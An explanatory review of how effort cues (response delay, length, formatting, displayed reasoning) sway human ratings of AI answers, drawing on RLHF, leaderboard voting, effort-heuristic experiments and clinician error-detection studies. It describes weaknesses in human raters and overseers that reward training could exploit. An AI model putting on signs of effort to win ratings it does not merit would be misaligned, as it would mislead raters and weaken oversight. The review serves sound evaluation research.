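# Effort cues in human ratings of AI answers: waiting time, length, formatting and visible reasoning

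## What are effort cues, and how could they distort human ratings of AI answers?

An effort cue is a visible sign that work went into an answer, such as a wait before it appears, its length, an elaborate layout or a display of reasoning. People who judge AI chatbots' answers see these cues along with the content and cannot easily ignore them. Developers use these judgments to train models and compile public rankings, and some organisations rely on a human reviewer to catch a wrong output before anyone acts on it. When people mistake signs of effort for quality, the mistake affects the models, rankings and decisions that depend on their judgments.

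### How people rate AI answers

A rater is a person who judges AI answers. Raters include paid annotators, subject experts, and volunteers who vote on public websites. They may score a single answer, choose between two answers to the same request, or give a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect".

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a sample scale from 1 to 5 on which the top score means "correct, clear, and notably helpful". Because one number covers accuracy, clarity and usefulness, nobody can tell afterwards which of them the rater had in mind. Scales for comparing two answers typically have five points, from a strong preference for answer A to a strong preference for answer B, with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used eight points, which leaves no room for a tie, and then reduced the ratings to a win or loss for training. Everyday users often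 see only a thumbs up and a thumbs down.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of raters for an overall score and a separate group to mark, yes or no, whether the same answers contained each of ten kinds of error, including factual errors. They expected surface features to influence overall scores, because raters look for shortcuts and checking a fact takes more effort than noticing fluent prose.

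Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. In Lambert's outline, developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts the answer a rater would prefer. Then they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Raters only choose between the answers on the screen, and both answers may be wrong.

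Evaluators use the same formats to find out which model is better. On Chatbot Arena, a public voting site now called Arena, a user sends one request to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The site turns the votes into a strength score for each model.

In human oversight, a person reviews a system's output and can overrule it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", such as preventing harm. A reviewer who accepts whatever looks thorough does not provide effective oversight by that definition.

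In all these settings, the interface can affect the ratings. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats raters' judgments as survey responses, which depend on the interface as well as on what people want. Lambert writes that researchers have not thoroughly studied how small interface changes affect ratings.

### The four cues

Latency is the wait between sending a request and seeing the first word of the answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) call it time to first token, where tokens are the small pieces of text that a model produces in sequence. Designers of computer interfaces long treated such waits purely as a drawback, but chatbot users can also take a wait as a sign that the model is thinking. Lambert remarks that users may think a model less intelligent if it replies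 too fast, even though they want their answers sooner.

Length is the number of words or tokens in an answer. Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies, so a rater who picks the longer answer because it covers more of the question is not showing length bias.

Formatting includes headings, bold text, lists and tables. Lambert prints two replies to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence that recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The other has headings, a numbered list and bullet points, and looks far more worked out. It also contains advice that the first lacks, on alcohol, morning light and when to see a clinician. A rater who prefers the second reply could be responding to its layout, its length or the extra advice.

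Visible reasoning is any display of the steps behind an answer. Reasoning models generate intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer, and a product may show it raw, summarize it or hide it. The answer itself may also include worked steps. Effort cues tend to occur together, since a long trace takes time to generate and, when shown, fills the screen with text.

### Evidence, carrier or confound

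A preference for the answer that seems to have taken more effort is therefore hard to interpret. The diagram below shows how a cue and a rating can become linked.

```
Work on the answer ---------> Quality of content -----> Rating
        |                              ^                   ^
        |                              | carrier           | confound
        |                              |                   |
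        +---------> Effort cue --------+-------------------+
```

On the left, extra work by the model produces both a better answer and a longer wait. The wait is then evidence of quality, but removing the wait would not make the answer worse. A rater who cannot check the content has some reason to judge by the wait, provided that slower answers from that system are better.

A cue can also carry useful content, in which case removing it makes the answer worse. For example, a recipe with quantities is longer than one without, and worked steps let a reader find where a calculation goes wrong.

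The problem is a cue's direct effect on ratings. In research on ratings, a confound is a feature that changes a judgment for reasons other than the quality being judged. Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for an outside factor that influences both a supposed cause and its effect, and call a feature on the path from cause to effect a mediator. The literature on AI ratings mixes the two terms, and Dubois and colleagues apply both to length.

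Their own diagram has a direct route from a model to the verdict on its answer, through quality, and an indirect route through length. They estimate what the verdict would be if both answers had the same length. This removes the reward for padding, but probably also some of the reward for useful detail, because detail makes an answer longer too. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test, calling a feature spurious if it makes no difference to an answer's expected true quality, given the request and all the other measured features. Length may well not be spurious by that test, since several mechanisms operate through it, and preference data alone cannot fully settle the causal question.

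Past votes often cannot show which feature of an answer raters preferred, because the features always occur together in the data. If every long answer in a dataset is also the more accurate one, a preference for length and a preference for accuracy predict exactly the same votes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state formally in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the effects of perfectly correlated features cannot be separated, and that separating the effects of strongly correlated ones requires large amounts of data. They add that the user can influence both the question and the rating. Medical experts, for example, may ask niche questions, receive replies full of jargon, and like such replies more than other users would.

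Statistical correction has the same weakness. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that the length adjustment of Dubois and colleagues includes no check that the data contain answers of comparable length, and may give bad estimates where they don't.

In a study by Hosking and colleagues, overall scores rose with how assertive an answer sounded (the correlation was 0.68), but it was unclear whether assertive answers were better or whether better answers struck people as assertive. The researchers had also instructed models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, but the cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer factual claims that could be wrong. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers had to check 300 examples for each error type themselves.

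An experiment can separate the routes by holding the content fixed, changing only the cue, and randomly assigning who sees which version. A wait is easy to isolate. Tan and colleagues' server held back the model's reply until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, then released it at the same speed in every group, so the delay could not improve the text. Bold type is nearly as easy to add or remove. Length is harder to isolate because extra words usually add information, so an experimenter needs padding that someone has checked for new information. A reasoning trace can be shown above an unchanged final answer, but the trace may contain a visible mistake, and a rater who marks the answer down for that mistake is responding to content.

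An experiment of this kind shows how much raters rely on a cue, but not whether relying on it is wise. To find that out, researchers have to check whether the cue predicts quality in answers produced in the ordinary way.

### How a cue can reverse a vote

Reward models and public rankings commonly rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise wins and losses into a strength score for each competitor. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

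P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. It equals the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that A wins, so a difference of zero gives each answer an even chance.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5, so the formula gives A about 62% of the votes. If B also has an effort cue worth 0.8, the difference becomes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and A's share falls to about 43%. B now gets most of the votes, although A's content is unchanged and still better.

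The vote count alone would not reveal the cue's effect, because the share would also be 43% if B were truly better by 0.3 and raters ignored the cue. A test could reveal it by comparing B with the cue against B without it. Since the content is the same, the version with the cue should win about 69% of the time. Style control is a statistical substitute for such a test. It adds measured differences in length and formatting to the formula.

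An effort cue shifts raters' choices most when the two answers are close in quality. If quality favoured A by 3 instead of 0.5, the same cue would cut A's share only from about 95% to 90%.

### Accepting more answers is not the same as judging better

When raters judge answers as correct or incorrect, researchers need other measures. The acceptance rate is the share of answers that raters call correct, reported separately for right and wrong answers. Discrimination is how well raters tell right answers from wrong ones. The distinction comes from signal detection theory, a framework for yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs.

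The figures in this table are hypothetical. Raters see 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, first without an effort cue and then with one.

| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 | 75 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 55 |
| Correct verdicts out of 200 | 120 | 120 |

Accuracy stays at 60% because raters accept 15 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. A study that reported only accuracy would show no effect, while one that looked only at right answers would show an improvement. The effect on accuracy depends on the share of answers that are right. At the same acceptance rates, the cue would raise accuracy from 60% to 72% if nine in ten answers were right, and lower it to 48% if nine in ten were wrong.

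Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured both quantities for people who receive advice from an AI system. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two acceptance rates after each is converted to a position on the normal curve. Response bias, c, measures a person's general readiness to accept advice and is lower for people who accept more readily. In the invented example, d′ rises only from 0.51 to 0.55 while c falls from 0 to −0.40, so nearly all of the change is in willingness to accept.

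People can be both reluctant to follow AI advice and not very good at picking out the advice worth following. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice in 34% of cases when it was right and in about 20% when it was wrong. These systems gave a label or a probability, sometimes with a confidence level, so the figures do not show how people treat written answers.

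Nor does a cue have to raise acceptance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) deals with AI judges, language models that stand in for human raters, and sets out opposing hypotheses about longer displays of procedure. A convincing display might make errors harder to catch, which would lower discrimination. Extra detail might instead give the judge more to verify and so increase the rejection of sound work, with discrimination intact. (The sign of c there is the reverse of the one that Berger and colleagues use: a more negative value means a stronger tendency to reject.)

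### What the rater is asked

Studies of effort cues measure different things. Preference, or liking, is which answer someone would rather have. Perceived thoughtfulness is how much care they think went into an answer, and trust is how willing they are to believe it. Confidence, in the stricter studies, is the probability they give that the answer is correct. Judged correctness is whether they decide the answer is correct.

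Ratings of different qualities can change separately. Tan and colleagues had participants rate a chatbot's responses on seven statements, including that the responses were "thoughtful and took the nuances of the task into account" and "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant". The length of the wait affected ratings of thoughtfulness and usefulness, but the researchers detected no effect on trust, clarity, relevance, understanding or whether the responses met expectations. Nobody in the study judged whether a particular answer was correct, so it cannot show that a wait makes people accept errors.

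Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both people's confidence in AI answers and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In one set of experiments, 179 people read AI answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The shortest explanations stated only the answer and how sure the model was, in about 9 words, while the long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Longer explanations raised confidence. The researchers also calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, with moderate statistical evidence that the two did not differ. The long explanations contained reasons that the short ones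 lacked, so length was not the only difference, but those reasons did not help people tell right answers from wrong.

Judged correctness is the outcome closest to what oversight needs, but it is the most expensive to study because someone has to know which answers are right. Researchers therefore tend to use exam and trivia questions with an answer key, or pay experts to check each answer, whereas preference votes can cover any request a user types.

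## Why do people read effort as a sign of quality?

Checking an AI answer can take time and knowledge that a rater does not have. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one instead without noticing, which psychologists call attribute substitution. It is easier to judge how much work seems to have gone into an answer than how good it is, so raters may judge quality by apparent effort. This rule of thumb is called the effort heuristic.

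The best-known experiments on whether people read effort as a sign of quality deal with art and online services. The researchers measured how much people liked or valued something but did not ask them to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the results cannot show that signs of effort make anyone accept an error.

### Poems, paintings and armour

Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004), in *The Effort Heuristic*, ran three experiments in which they kept an object the same and changed only how long people believed it had taken to make. In the first, all participants read the same poem, but some learned that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others that it had taken 18 hours. The 18-hour group rated the poem higher, on a score that combined enjoyment with quality, and gave a higher estimate of what a poetry magazine would pay for it.

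The second experiment used two paintings by the artist Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. The researchers told half of the participants that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26 hours, and told the other half the reverse. Participants preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought that one had. Their estimates of the paintings' value followed the same pattern. Participants who described themselves as art experts seemed to rely on the stated hours as much as novices did. This is a reason not to assume that expert raters are immune, although the researchers didn't test how much these participants knew about art, and experts can't check a painting against a correct answer.

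In Kruger and colleagues' third experiment, people rated pictures of medieval arms and armour. For the last piece, half of them read that the blacksmith had worked on it for 110 hours, and half read that he had worked for 15. The sharpness of the picture also varied. Ratings were higher with the longer time, and the difference was larger when the picture was blurred and people could see less of the armour. A rater who cannot follow a proof, or has no time to look up the sources an answer cites, is in a similar position.

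Later evidence for the effect is uneven. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the poem and painting experiments with participants from MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They confirmed the result for the paintings but not for the poem. They revised the poem experiment and ran it on Prolific, a similar recruitment site, with mixed results. They did not repeat the armour experiment, which produced the finding about blurred pictures, and a public atlas of replications lists no other attempt to repeat the work of Kruger and colleagues. So that finding, which bears most directly on AI ratings, seems to rest on a single experiment from 2004.

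The difference may arise because few people know whether 18 hours is a long time to spend on a poem, while anyone who sees 4 hours next to 26 can tell which is more. If so, effort cues would affect raters more when they compare two answers side by side than when they score one alone. This guess is worth testing because developers and public voting sites rely heavily on side-by-side comparisons.

### Good work may take effort or talent

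Long hours do not always count in a maker's favour, since they could also mean that the maker was struggling. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, tested whether people interpret effort differently depending on which everyday belief about art they have in mind. In one experiment, they presented participants with the idea that good art takes either effort or talent. In the other, they changed only the order of two questions, so that some people judged the quality of the work first and others the talent of the artist.

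In both experiments, people inferred high quality from high effort when they had the belief about effort in mind, but not when they were thinking of talent. Cho and Schwarz conclude that people can form such rules of thumb on the spot, and that the rule they use can depend on the judgment they have to make.

This makes the effort heuristic seem more like an inference from a background belief than a fixed bias. It may also help explain why the poem experiment was hard to repeat, since someone who thinks poetry comes from inspiration has no reason to be impressed by 18 hours of work.

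Chatbot users could draw on either belief. They might take a long wait to mean that the model is being careful or that the question is too hard for it. Lambert's remark that users may think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast fits the first reading. Raters who have to judge how capable the model seems before they judge how good the answer is might lean toward the second. But Cho and Schwarz studied judgments of art, so their experiments give only a reason to check the order of questions on a rating form.

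### The labour illusion

A website does not get tired, so it offers a good test of whether people credit machines with effort too. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) reports five experiments with imitation travel and dating sites. In the first, 266 people looked for the same trip on a travel site and received the same list of flights and prices. Some saw the list immediately, while the rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds in front of a progress bar. Some of those who waited also saw a changing list of the airline and fare sites the service was supposedly searching, along with a growing list of the fares it had supposedly found.

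Afterwards, everyone rated on 7-point scales whether the service was high quality, whether they would want to use it, what they would pay for it, and whether other people would approve of it. The average of the four ratings, which served as the measure of perceived value, was 5.36 among people who saw the display of work and 4.96 among people who saw only the progress bar, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Perceived value was higher with the display at every waiting time, although it tended to fall as the wait grew longer. The researchers report similar results for the question about quality alone.

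In the second experiment, 118 people chose between two competing sites after trying both, one that gave instant results and one that made them wait. When the slower site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60 seconds. So waiting alone and seeing work being done are different cues, which also matters for chatbots that wait or show "thinking".

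Buell and Norton's explanation is reciprocity, meaning that people see a service working on their behalf, feel grateful, and value it more in return. Their third experiment, with 143 people, tested this against simpler explanations. Some participants read "We are preparing to search 100 sites" above a list of the sites, then waited 30 seconds with only a progress bar. The average value people gave the service was 3.82 with the bar and no list, 4.49 with the list and then the bar, and 5.13 with a live display. Yet people who read the list thought the service had searched about 53 sites, while those who watched the display guessed about 28. The display's advantage therefore did not come from a belief that the service had searched more sites. Reduced uncertainty did not explain it either, because people reported similar levels of unease with and without the display.

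The evidence for gratitude is weaker. In a statistical model of the answers, the display was associated with higher perceived effort, perceived effort with more gratitude, and gratitude with higher ratings of value. But the researchers randomly assigned only the display. They asked about value before effort and gratitude, so people who already liked the site may have rated it higher on everything else. The questions also overlapped. The gratitude measure included how positive people felt toward the company, and the effort measure included how thorough the search had been.

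People may rate an answer higher because they are grateful for the apparent effort or because they infer that the answer is more thorough. The difference matters for AI ratings because a paid annotator comparing two anonymous answers has little reason to be grateful to either model, but may still infer that the answer showing more apparent effort is more thorough.

A fourth experiment varied the amount of work. All 116 participants waited 30 seconds, and the service then reported searching either 3 sites or 36, with the same best result in both cases. The display raised perceived value from 4.46 to 4.89, but the number of sites had no detectable effect, even though people noticed the difference. The amount of work may still have mattered somewhat, because the sample was small and, when the two conditions were analyzed separately, the display's benefit was statistically reliable only for the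 36-site search.

### When a display of work backfires

The fifth experiment used a dating site, where the researchers could change how good the result looked. The site "searched" 127 possible matches and showed each of its 280 users a profile with a compatibility score of 96.4%. Only the photograph varied. Other people had rated the photographs in advance as attractive, average or unattractive. The table gives the perceived value of the site for the attractive and unattractive photographs.

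| | Attractive photo | Unattractive photo |
|---|---|---|
| Instant result | 3.34 | 3.24 |
| 15 seconds, progress bar | 3.05 | 3.23 |
| 15 seconds, display of work | 4.06 | 2.47 |
| 30 seconds, progress bar | 3.11 | 2.58 |
| 30 seconds, display of work | 3.42 | 2.10 |

With an attractive photo, a 15-second display of work produced the highest score, but its lead over the instant result fell just short of statistical significance. With an unattractive photo, the same display lowered the score well below the instant result's. Buell and Norton conclude that people blame a service that shows its effort but delivers a poor result.

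The users could see for themselves whether they liked the photograph, but an error in an AI answer is often harder to see. If a rater notices the error, the dating result suggests that a display of hard work could lower the answer's rating. If the rater misses it, the display may raise the rating just as it would for a sound answer.

The benefit of the display began to shrink after about 30 seconds of waiting on the travel site and after 15 seconds on the dating site. Buell and Norton suggest that people were used to faster results from dating sites, and that the best waiting time depends on what users expect.

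### When effort is a reasonable guide

Judging by effort can be reasonable. Buell and Norton point to health care, personal services, and legal and financial advice, where more time with the provider often means better service. A client who cannot judge a contract can still see whether the lawyer spent an hour or a minute on it.

The value of such a sign depends on how much more often it accompanies good work than poor work. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

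odds of good quality, given the sign = odds before seeing it × P(sign | good) / P(sign | poor)

Suppose that half of a workshop's swords are good, and that 80% of the good ones and 40% of the poor ones took long hours to make. Good swords are then twice as likely as poor ones to have taken long hours, so learning that a sword did raises the probability that it is good from 50% to about 67%. A buyer who can test the blade needs this information less, and should count the hours only for what they add to the test. On this view, people were sensible to rely more on the blacksmith's hours when the picture was blurred, as long as better armour does tend to take longer to make.

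Whether people read effort as a sign of quality depends on the task. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues, 2025) reviews how psychologists measure creativity. On open-ended tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, the first ideas tend to be the least creative, and people who persist reach better ones. On puzzles with a single correct solution, psychologists treat fewer attempts as better performance. By that standard, signs of long work would be more encouraging for an essay than for a riddle.

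Extra effort can also leave the result no better. In an experiment in *Work More, Then Feel More*, people wrote advertising slogans under conditions that demanded either high or low effort. Those who had worked harder rated their own slogans at 4.84 on average, compared with 3.95 for the others. But 24 independent judges who rated all 35 slogans found no reliable difference (2.54 against 2.48 on a 7-point scale). The writers were responding to their own effort rather than someone else's, but having people who don't know about the effort judge the results is also a way to test whether effort is informative in other cases.

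In a real kitchen, the effect of seeing the work can be hard to separate from the effect of better work. Buell, Kim and Tsay (2014), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, set up silent video links between the cooks and customers of a university dining hall. Without video, satisfaction with the food was 4.68 out of 7. When only the customers could see the cooks, it was 4.87, which was not a reliable improvement, although fewer than a fifth of customers had noticed the screens. When only the cooks could see the customers, satisfaction rose to 5.15, which the researchers attribute to better cooking. It reached 5.49 when both could see each other.

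Cooking time was a poor guide to these differences. The cooks took longer than normal when they could see the customers but the customers couldn't see them. When both could see each other, the cooks worked faster than normal and the food scored highest. The researchers observed that staff overcooked fewer items in that condition.

### Why the guide fails for machines

People who spend long hours making something give up other work to do it. A blacksmith, for example, has little reason to spend 110 hours on a piece that will turn out badly. A machine can produce many signs of effort with almost no effort. Buell and Norton's travel site showed the same animated search whether it ran for 10 seconds or 60, and returned the same flights. Tan and colleagues' server could hold back a chatbot's reply for 20 seconds without changing its quality. If a system attaches such signs to every answer, they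 appear equally often on good and poor answers, so the ratio in the formula is 1 and the signs should not change anyone's opinion. If it attaches them mainly to weak answers, they become evidence of poor quality.

Low effort also doesn't have to mean low quality, because a machine can do good work quickly. *Dream machine* (2026), a discussion of AI and creative work, gives the example of a photorealistic image that once took 100 hours to make and now takes 10 seconds. People used to have reason to expect only a sketch from such a short production time, but that no longer holds for this kind of image.

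Some machine effort is real, and a reasoning model's extra steps may improve its answer. But harder questions can need more steps and still lead to more mistakes, so a model's slowest answers could be its least reliable, even if each would have been worse with less time. A rater cannot tell from the finished answers alone whether a model's slower answers are more or less reliable, and would need data on how often its slow and fast answers are right.

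People still seem to use the heuristic when they know a machine did the work. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 70 university students about creative works by people and by AI. Videos of the process and records of the time spent had the strongest influence on how authentic and valuable the students considered a work. The students clearly preferred human work, but signs of effort also improved their opinion of AI-generated work. The survey was small and covered only value and authenticity, so it does not show how people would judge a factual answer.

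People may respond differently to a display of effort if they know it is fake. Buell and Norton see no ethical problem in showing customers work that a service really does, but consider an invented display closer to being unethical. They also warn, based on earlier research, that effort can have less effect on perceived quality when people suspect manipulation.

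## How well do raters notice errors in the answers they prefer?

A rater who misses an error doesn't mark the answer down for it, so a wrong answer can look as good as a right one. Even a small effort cue can then determine which gets more votes. The more errors raters miss, the more these cues can affect the results.

### Factual errors and overall scores

Hosking and colleagues had two groups of crowd workers judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group gave overall scores and the other marked errors. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the user had written lowered it much less.

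The study can't fully distinguish raters who missed factual errors from raters who noticed them and didn't mind, but several details suggest that missed errors were a large part of the problem. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the workers who marked errors scored 0.94 for refusals and only 0.64 for factual errors, which are harder to spot and may require a search. These workers had instructions to use Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and their median earnings exceeded £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

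The workers who marked errors also gave overall scores, which tracked the errors more closely than the other group's scores did. People seem to give errors more weight once they have had to look for them.

General impressions affected the error marks too. Hosking and colleagues included some answers written for a different request. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although a mismatch with the request affects neither factuality nor consistency. The researchers suspect that people form an early opinion of an answer and then judge its details to fit. If so, raters might check an answer less carefully when it looks thorough at first glance. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also describes evaluators who confused or merged their criteria when judging chatbot answers.

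### Errors in confident answers

Hosking and colleagues' second experiment tested whether style affects the errors people report. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language, and collected 1,500 answers. Assertiveness is a matter of tone and not an effort cue, but it is a useful comparison because they measured judged errors as well as liking. The table gives the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, that had a factual error according to the crowd workers and according to the researchers' own check of a smaller sample.

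| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in those as in the cautious ones. Complex language did not significantly change the workers' estimates. Technical vocabulary is arguably closer to an effort cue than a confident tone is, so this result is a reason not to assume that every sign of sophistication makes people more trusting.

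These figures are rough. The tone instructions changed the content as well as the style, so the true error rates probably differed between the groups. The researchers checked 300 answers for factual errors, about 60 in each of five styles, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. They also served as the experts in a test of their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. They combined the crowd's marks by majority, which excluded errors that only one worker noticed, so individual workers may have caught more than the table suggests. Still, these problems alone are unlikely to explain a gap between 2% and 25%.

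### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid the dispute over who is right by planting the errors themselves. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited them by hand. Some versions were correct, some contained minor errors such as invented names or wrong numbers, and some contained major errors. Asked about stress, one version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

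Wu and Aji used 377 crowd workers and 20 raters they call experts. The experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but did not necessarily have special knowledge of the questions' subjects. Both groups chose the better of two answers or declared a tie, so the study measured preference.

Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings, the chess version of the Bradley-Terry score, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Their ratings imply the following results for a correct answer of about 100 words against a flawed one of the same length. A tie counts as half a win, so 50% would mean the errors made no difference.

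| Errors in the other answer | Crowd workers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| One minor | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor | 58% | 69% |
| Several major | 59% | 83% |

The crowd workers barely favoured a correct answer over one with major errors. The graduates were much better at noticing major errors, but almost as bad as the crowd workers at noticing a single minor one. The graduates' figures are less certain because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs. They also spent about two minutes on each pair, while the crowd workers could submit after 20 seconds, so time as well as education may explain the graduates' advantage.

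When errors lower ratings so little, other features can easily outweigh them. The crowd workers rated the 100-word answers with major errors above correct 50-word answers, by 1025 points to 970. The graduates rated the correct answers higher, by 1029 to 892.

Wu and Aji also asked raters to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. The crowd workers still gave short correct answers (963) and short answers with major errors (955) almost the same accuracy rating. Asking about accuracy separately therefore isn't enough if raters don't check the answers.

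The same weakness appears in medical advice. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that participants judged low-accuracy AI answers to be about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. These judgments of validity and trust are closer to what oversight needs than a preference vote is.

### What clinicians reward

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied raters with relevant training. More than 700 clinicians in at least 28 countries made 26,804 choices between pairs of medical answers without knowing which of 13 models had written them. They also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness. A score of −1 or −2 meant a clinically meaningful failure.

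The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%. Across the twelve models in the main table, preference and harmlessness failures were almost uncorrelated (about −0.06, calculated from the table). The paper reports a correlation of −0.61, which the table does not reproduce. But the models did not all answer the same cases, and some had to interpret ECG images, on which failure was very common, so comparing whole models gives only weak evidence about what clinicians reward.

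In about 5,160 comparisons, the same clinician voted for one answer and scored both. The chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one on harmlessness in only 4.0% of these comparisons, and on accuracy in 2.1%. It scored no higher on harmlessness in 46.0% and no higher on accuracy in 39.0%. Elhassan and colleagues treat these larger figures as a warning that many votes carry no information about safety.

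Most of those cases are ties, and a tie may just mean that both answers were equally safe. When clinicians scored the two answers differently, they voted for the more harmless one about 93% of the time and the more accurate one about 97% of the time, though they may have adjusted some scores to fit their votes.

These raters did not knowingly choose polish over safety, but an error that a clinician missed would affect neither the vote nor the score. In 19.8% of the votes, the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one on any safety criterion, so something else must have decided the choice.

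Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the votes from different groups of features. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect prediction, predictions from accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, those from length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588, and those from all the features together scored 0.731. Their conclusion that surface features outweigh safety goes too far, because completeness partly depends on content, and the two groups overlap so much that adding one to the other doesn't improve the predictions much.

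Winning answers were also longer than losing ones, but clinicians had no reason to take length as a sign of accuracy in this collection. They gave long answers a failing accuracy score in 49.6% of ratings, compared with 24.1% for short answers, and the gap for harmlessness was about as wide. These figures don't show that extra words make an answer worse, because longer answers may have been more common in harder cases. Failures were also more common when the description of the patient was long.

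### Does expertise protect raters?

Expertise helps people resist wrong advice, but even very experienced people sometimes follow it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms classified correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

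The suggestion was only a category, with no fluent text, layout or reasoning, so people can defer to a machine without any effort cue. An experiment on effort cues therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same wrong answer without the cue.

Training in how AI systems fail does not remove the problem either. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. All could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those physicians had an average diagnostic score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who saw only sound suggestions. The drop on the three cases with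 planted errors was presumably about twice as large. But the trial had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show whether physicians did worse with the flawed suggestions than they would have with no help.

Physicians also miss errors in text they are supposed to review. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors. Three quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

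However, raters sometimes prefer shorter answers. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT 3.5 with physicians on 70 medication questions from hospital staff. The median answer was 186 words for ChatGPT and 77 for the physicians. Three doctors with different amounts of experience preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time.

The three doctors largely agreed on which answer was better (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but agreed much less on which answers contained errors (0.49). A specialist with 23 years' experience reported factual errors in 39 of the 70 chatbot answers, while a doctor with four years' experience reported them in 23 and one with one year's experience in 32. The specialist also reported the most errors in the physicians' answers, so may have been stricter as well as better informed. All three doctors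 had helped write the study, and they recognised the AI's answers almost every time, so their preference could reflect a distrust of AI as well as the quality of the answers.

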